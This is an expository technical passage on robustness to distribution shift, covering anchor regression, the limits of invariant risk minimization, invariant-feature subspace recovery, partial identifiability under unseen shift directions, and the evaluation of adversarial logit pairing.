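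The guarantee assumes that linear equations connect all the variables, including hidden ones, and that a shift adds some amount to one or more of them. The quantity above then equals the worst-case squared error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times the typical size of those movements. The equality is exact, whereas the CoRe theorem for small shifts gives an approximation.

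One of the paper's examples shows what this protection costs. The anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $H$ is a hidden variable, and $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The causal effect of $X$ on $Y$ is 1, but ordinary regression gives 1.67 because $H$ raises both. In the new data, a constant $t$ takes the place of $A$. The expected squared errors are as follows:

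| Method | Coefficient | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 2.24$ | $t = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal effect ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ guarantees an error of at most 4.43 for all shifts up to $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$, and no other coefficient has a lower worst case over that range. It is the best of the three methods for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5. Ordinary regression is better for smaller shifts, and the causal effect is better for larger ones. So the user has to guess how strong future shifts will be, and the training data don't help with that.

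The causal coefficient isn't always the safe choice either. In a second example, where the shift acts on the hidden variable $H$, it does worse than both ordinary and anchor regression at every shift strength. Anchor regression's guarantee also covers shifts in hidden variables and in $Y$ itself, as long as the anchor shifted them during training.

Raising $\gamma$ never adds a new direction, though. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the model from the ten hospitals would withstand an enormous change in brightness but still have no guarantee against a change in grain.

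### How many domains it takes to expose every style feature

If the training domains had moved every style feature, no unseen directions would be left. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many domains IRM needs for this. In its model, an image has core features and $d_e$ style features. For class $y = \pm 1$, the core features have mean $y\mu_c$ in every domain, while the style features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which vary by domain. Each domain has unlimited data, so a shortage of examples can't explain any failure.

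If the image is a linear function of these features, whether IRM ignores style depends on the number of domains. With more domains than the $d_e$ style features, and leaving aside degenerate cases, every useful solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores style completely. With $d_e$ domains or fewer, if their style means are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the constraint while using style, and has a lower training loss than the best model that uses only core features. IRM minimises training loss subject to its constraint, so its solution then uses style.

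A small example shows how a model can satisfy the constraint and still depend on style. Suppose the style features are brightness and contrast, each with variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. The table gives the mean of each feature for class 1, and the means for class −1 have the opposite sign.

| | Brightness | Contrast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Training domain 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
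| New domain | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each feature alone relates differently to the class in the two training domains, so IRM would reject it. But their sum has mean 4 and variance 2 in both, and the best classifier multiplies it by $2 \times 4/2 = 4$ in both. The sum therefore passes as invariant, but it predicts the wrong class in the new domain. If there were a third training domain with means of 1 and 1, the sum would no longer pass, and neither would any other combination of the two features. In general, each training domain adds an equation that a misleading combination has to satisfy, and each style feature adds an unknown.

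For inputs of 1,000 numbers with 10 core features, Arjovsky and colleagues' own theorem requires roughly 1,090 domains, compared with Rosenfeld's threshold of 990. Holding out one PACS domain leaves three for training, which would be enough for two style features. A model that uses only style features can satisfy the constraint and outperform one that uses the core features in every training domain where its style signal is strong enough.

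The nonlinear case is worse because the number of domains no longer determines whether training yields an invariant model. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model using balls centred on each training domain's style means. The model uses only core features for images inside a ball and predicts like an ordinarily trained model for all others. With 100 style features of variance 1, an image typically lies at a distance of about 10 from its domain's mean. If the balls have a radius of about 14, at most 4 in a million training images fall outside them. The IRM penalty is then close to zero, and the number of examples needed to distinguish this model from a truly invariant one grows exponentially with the number of style features.

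In a new domain far from all the balls, nearly every image falls outside them, so the model behaves like one trained in the ordinary way. If the link between style and class reverses strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%.

This proves that the IRM objective allows such a model, but not that training would find it. IRM's success on the coloured digits isn't evidence against this result, because every combination of digit and colour in the reversed domain also occurs in training, just at a different frequency. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* cites a related argument that IRM can beat ordinary training only when the domains overlap substantially.

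### Domains that add nothing, and domains that are enough

More domains don't necessarily help the practical version of IRM, which only checks whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces the coloured digits to two yes-or-no features. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain, 75% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The table shows half the expected squared error.

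| Method | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full definition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. Among predictors that treat the two classes symmetrically, four pass its check in every domain. One always predicts zero, one uses shape alone, and two use both shape and colour. The method picks the one with the lowest training loss. Adding any number of domains in which colour agrees more than 72% of the time would not change its choice.

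Neural networks trained on the actual images failed less severely. With a standard network, the practical version did about as badly in the test domain as ordinary training did.

The full definition also has problems. When two features are both invariant, the one that predicts better in training can have the higher worst-case loss in other domains. Another problem is sampling noise, which prevents any relationship from being exactly the same in two domains of a finite dataset. When the researchers changed the proportions in three domains by half a percentage point or less, only the predictor that always outputs zero still passed the strict test.

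Whether an invariance found in training carries over to new domains depends on how the domains vary. Suppose a parameter $\theta$ sets the distribution of each domain. If the distribution is only assumed to vary continuously with $\theta$, a feature can be stable at every setting below 0.25 and unstable above it, so even infinitely many domains from the lower range don't guarantee stability in the rest. But if the distribution is an analytic function of $\theta$, such as a polynomial, its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. For a finite set of possible inputs and labels, almost any two domains are then enough to guarantee invariance under the full definition. The practical version still needs a continuous range of domains. We cannot tell from the training domains whether the world has such a parameter.

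Other methods also get by with fewer domains than IRM. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, proved that two can be enough in Rosenfeld's linear model if the style variance differs between them. Their method has four steps:

1. In each domain, compute the covariance matrix of the inputs from one class.
2. Subtract one matrix from the other.
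3. Keep only the directions in which the difference is zero.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on those directions.

Core features have the same spread in every domain, so they cancel in step 2. All the style features remain, under the model's assumption that their variances rise and fall together. The method depends mostly on this assumption. If the grain in a scan had the same spread at both hospitals, the method would keep it as a core feature.

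A second version of the method compares class means instead of covariances. Like IRM, it needs more domains than there are style features, but it relies on fewer assumptions and always finds its optimum. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends the approach to more than two classes. The method then needs fewer domains because each class provides information about the style directions.

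Wang and colleagues also used both versions to replace the last layer of trained networks, treating each image's style label as its domain. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Data and network | Original last layer | Using means | Using covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
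| Waterbirds, CLIP | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |

These are large gains, and on Waterbirds the version that uses means still reached 73.4% when only a tenth of the training images were labelled. The version with the better theorem did best on three of the four rows but barely helped with CLIP's features, whose style variances may not change together as the theorem requires. None of these tests involves an unseen direction, because the test images have the same kinds of background as the training images, and the test text has the same negation words as the training text, only in different combinations.

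In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) make the weaker assumption that style covariances can take almost any form, as long as each domain adds some random variation of its own. In each round, their algorithm takes a fresh group of domains, finds the largest set of directions whose covariances within each class match across that group, and discards the other directions. A combination of style features may match across one group by coincidence, but it is unlikely to match across the next.

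Each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining style directions, so the number of domains needed grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$. If each round halved them, removing 1,000 style features would take about ten rounds. In the same setting, IRM can still fail with $d_e$ domains or fewer. Chen and colleagues mention that a simple algorithm needs only a constant number of domains here too, but they call it "extremely brittle" because it depends so closely on the assumed model.

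### Shifts in a direction that never varied

All of these counts assume that enough domains will eventually move every style feature. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what is still possible when they don't. (Kostin is also the first author of the later paper with the skin cancer example.) Their model is linear. In domain $e$,

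$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{*\top} X_e + \xi,$$

where $A_e$ is the domain's shift. The weights $\beta^*$ and the distribution of the noise $(\eta, \xi)$ are the same in every domain, and one reference domain has no shift. The two noise terms may be correlated, for instance because of a hidden common cause. An input can therefore be associated with $Y$ for two reasons. It may affect $Y$ through $\beta^*$, in which case the link survives a shift, or it may merely share noise with $Y$, in which case the link breaks.

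The directions in which the training domains shifted span a space

$$\mathcal{S} = \text{range}\Big[\sum_e \big(\Sigma_e + \mu_e\mu_e^\top\big)\Big],$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are the mean and covariance of $A_e$. To see why the data determine $\beta^*$ only within this space, compare the average product of inputs and outcome in the reference domain and in domain $e$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0] = \Sigma_\eta\beta^* + \Sigma_{\eta,\xi}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X_eY_e] = \big(\Sigma_e + \mu_e\mu_e^\top + \Sigma_\eta\big)\beta^* + \Sigma_{\eta,\xi}.$$

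Here $\Sigma_\eta$ is the covariance of the input noise and $\Sigma_{\eta,\xi}$ is its covariance with the outcome noise. Neither equation alone is enough to separate the effect of the inputs from that of the shared noise. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the noise terms and leaves $(\Sigma_e + \mu_e\mu_e^\top)\beta^*$, which determines $\beta^*$ in the directions in which the inputs shifted. In any other direction, one can change $\beta^*$, adjust the noise to compensate, and get the same means and covariances in every training domain.

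If only brightness varied among the ten hospitals, their scans show how $Y$ responds to a change in brightness. For grain, the scans show only an association with $Y$, which could be entirely a real effect or entirely due to shared noise.

Kostin and colleagues therefore look at the worst case twice over, across all permitted shifts and across all values of $\beta^*$ that fit the training data. This worst case would be infinite if $\beta^*$ could be arbitrarily large, so the user has to set a limit on its length. Let $c$ be the greatest length that the undetermined part of $\beta^*$ can then have. For a model with weights $\beta$, the worst-case risk is

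$$\gamma'\big(c + \lVert R^\top\beta\rVert\big)^2 + \gamma\,(\beta^{\mathcal S} - \beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{\mathcal S} - \beta) + \mathbb{E}_0\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big].$$

The last term is the error in the reference domain. The middle term covers shifts of strength (squared size) $\gamma$ in familiar directions, which $M_{\text{seen}}$ describes. It pulls the model towards $\beta^{\mathcal S}$, the part of $\beta^*$ that the data determine. The first term covers shifts of strength $\gamma'$ in new directions, the columns of $R$.

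Suppose the new direction is grain, with $\gamma' = 4$ and $c = 1$. If a model gives grain a weight of 0.5, the shift adds $4 \times (1 + 0.5)^2 = 9$ to its worst-case risk. In the worst case the true weight is −1, so the model's weight is off by 1.5, and a shift of size 2 produces an error of 3, or 9 when squared. Giving grain no weight reduces the added risk to $4 \times 1^2 = 4$. Ignoring grain is therefore better unless doing so raises the rest of the risk by more than 5, which it might if grain is very informative in ordinary scans.

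No model can avoid the remaining risk of 4, because nobody knows how $Y$ responds to grain. Once $\gamma'$ passes a certain threshold, the best possible model gives the new directions no weight, and its worst-case risk grows linearly with $\gamma'$. Below the threshold, it gives them some weight. In familiar directions, however, the best achievable risk levels off as the shift grows, because the right weights can be learned from the data.

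The formula also shows the value of knowing that grain is style. If grain comes only from the machine and has no effect on $Y$, its true weight and $c$ are both zero. A weight of 0.5 then adds $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ to the loss, while a weight of zero adds nothing, however strong the shift. Ignoring a feature therefore guarantees full protection only if we already know, from outside the training domains, that it has no effect on $Y$.

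Nothing in anchor regression reduces its weight on new directions, so when the shift is entirely new, its worst-case risk grows at the same rate as that of ordinary regression.

Kostin and colleagues tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They took 28 genes that are always active in undisturbed cells and predicted the activity of each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Other experiments had each suppressed one of those three genes, giving three kinds of shift per task. They trained on 10,691 undisturbed cells plus 20 cells from one experiment. The test cells came from the same experiment, the other two, or a mixture of them.

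When all the test cells came from the familiar experiment, anchor regression and a related method had the lowest errors. Once a third came from the other experiments, both did worse than ordinary regression. The new method did best in that case, and its lead grew as that share increased. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts got stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose significantly.

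This is good evidence, from real rather than simulated data, that protection against shifts in one direction can be useless or harmful against shifts in another. But each task has only three inputs, all measured and named. In an image, the directions of shift are latent, and the researchers leave nonlinear models and classification to future work.

### Attackers who search for the worst input

A new scanner changes all of a hospital's scans in much the same way. An attacker can change each scan differently, and chooses the change after seeing how the model reacts. If $v$ is a permitted change, the two worst cases compare as follows:

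$$\max_v\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X + v), Y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_v\, \ell(f(X + v), Y)\Big].$$

On the left one change has to serve for every input, and on the right each input gets its own.

The search matters a great deal when there are many pixels. Take a linear model with 10,000 pixels and a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on each, and let every pixel change by at most 0.03. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the logit typically moves by about 0.03. An attacker who matches each change's sign to the sign of the weight moves the logit by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.03 = 3$, a hundred times as far. A model can therefore look robust to random noise and still be easy to fool.

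Adversarial logit pairing applies the CoRe penalty to this problem. During training, a search finds an altered copy $x'$ of each image $x$ that the current model tends to get wrong, and the loss includes

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x) - f(x')\big)^2.$$

This is CoRe with groups of two, an image and its attacked copy. Two photographs of one person have natural differences that stay the same throughout training, but the attacked copy depends on the model and on how thorough the search for its weaknesses is, as in Volpi and colleagues' search for difficult training images. A model can lower this penalty by becoming robust, or by becoming hard for that particular search to attack.

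The second possibility seems to have happened. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that the method raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 1.5% to 27.9%. In the same year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reported in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that a stronger search for the same kind of small pixel change cut the accuracy of a network trained this way to 0.6%. So the penalty gave almost no protection even against the kind of attack it was designed for.

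A low penalty on attacked copies is poor evidence of robustness until somebody has tried hard to break the model in other ways. This isn't a problem for CoRe on photographs, where no attacker is searching for changes that fool the model.

Even real protection against one kind of attack may not extend to another. For example, one linear model might put a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 pixels, while another puts a weight of 5 on each of four pixels.

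| Attack | First model's logit moves by | Second model's logit moves by |
|---|---|---|
| Change every pixel by 0.03 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Change one pixel by 1 | 0.01 | 5 |

Training against the first attack favours the second model, but changing a single pixel can then fool that model. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that a trade-off between kinds of attack is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. Kostin and colleagues summarise this research as showing that training against one attack gives about as much robustness to a different attack as ordinary training does. They see the same cause in their own problem, where the model is also judged by an objective it never trained on.

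That summary is a little too strong as a general rule. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), one of the two studies it relies on, found that robustness to one kind of change doesn't always carry over to others and sometimes reduces robustness to them, so it may still help in some cases.

More recent results for changes that nobody optimised against the model are also mixed. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training mostly helped against other alterations. In Benelmostafa and Baroud's weather tests, varying the channel statistics helped in snow but hurt in rain and fog. Someone who expects all kinds of weather might accept that trade-off, but an attacker who could choose the weather would choose rain or fog.
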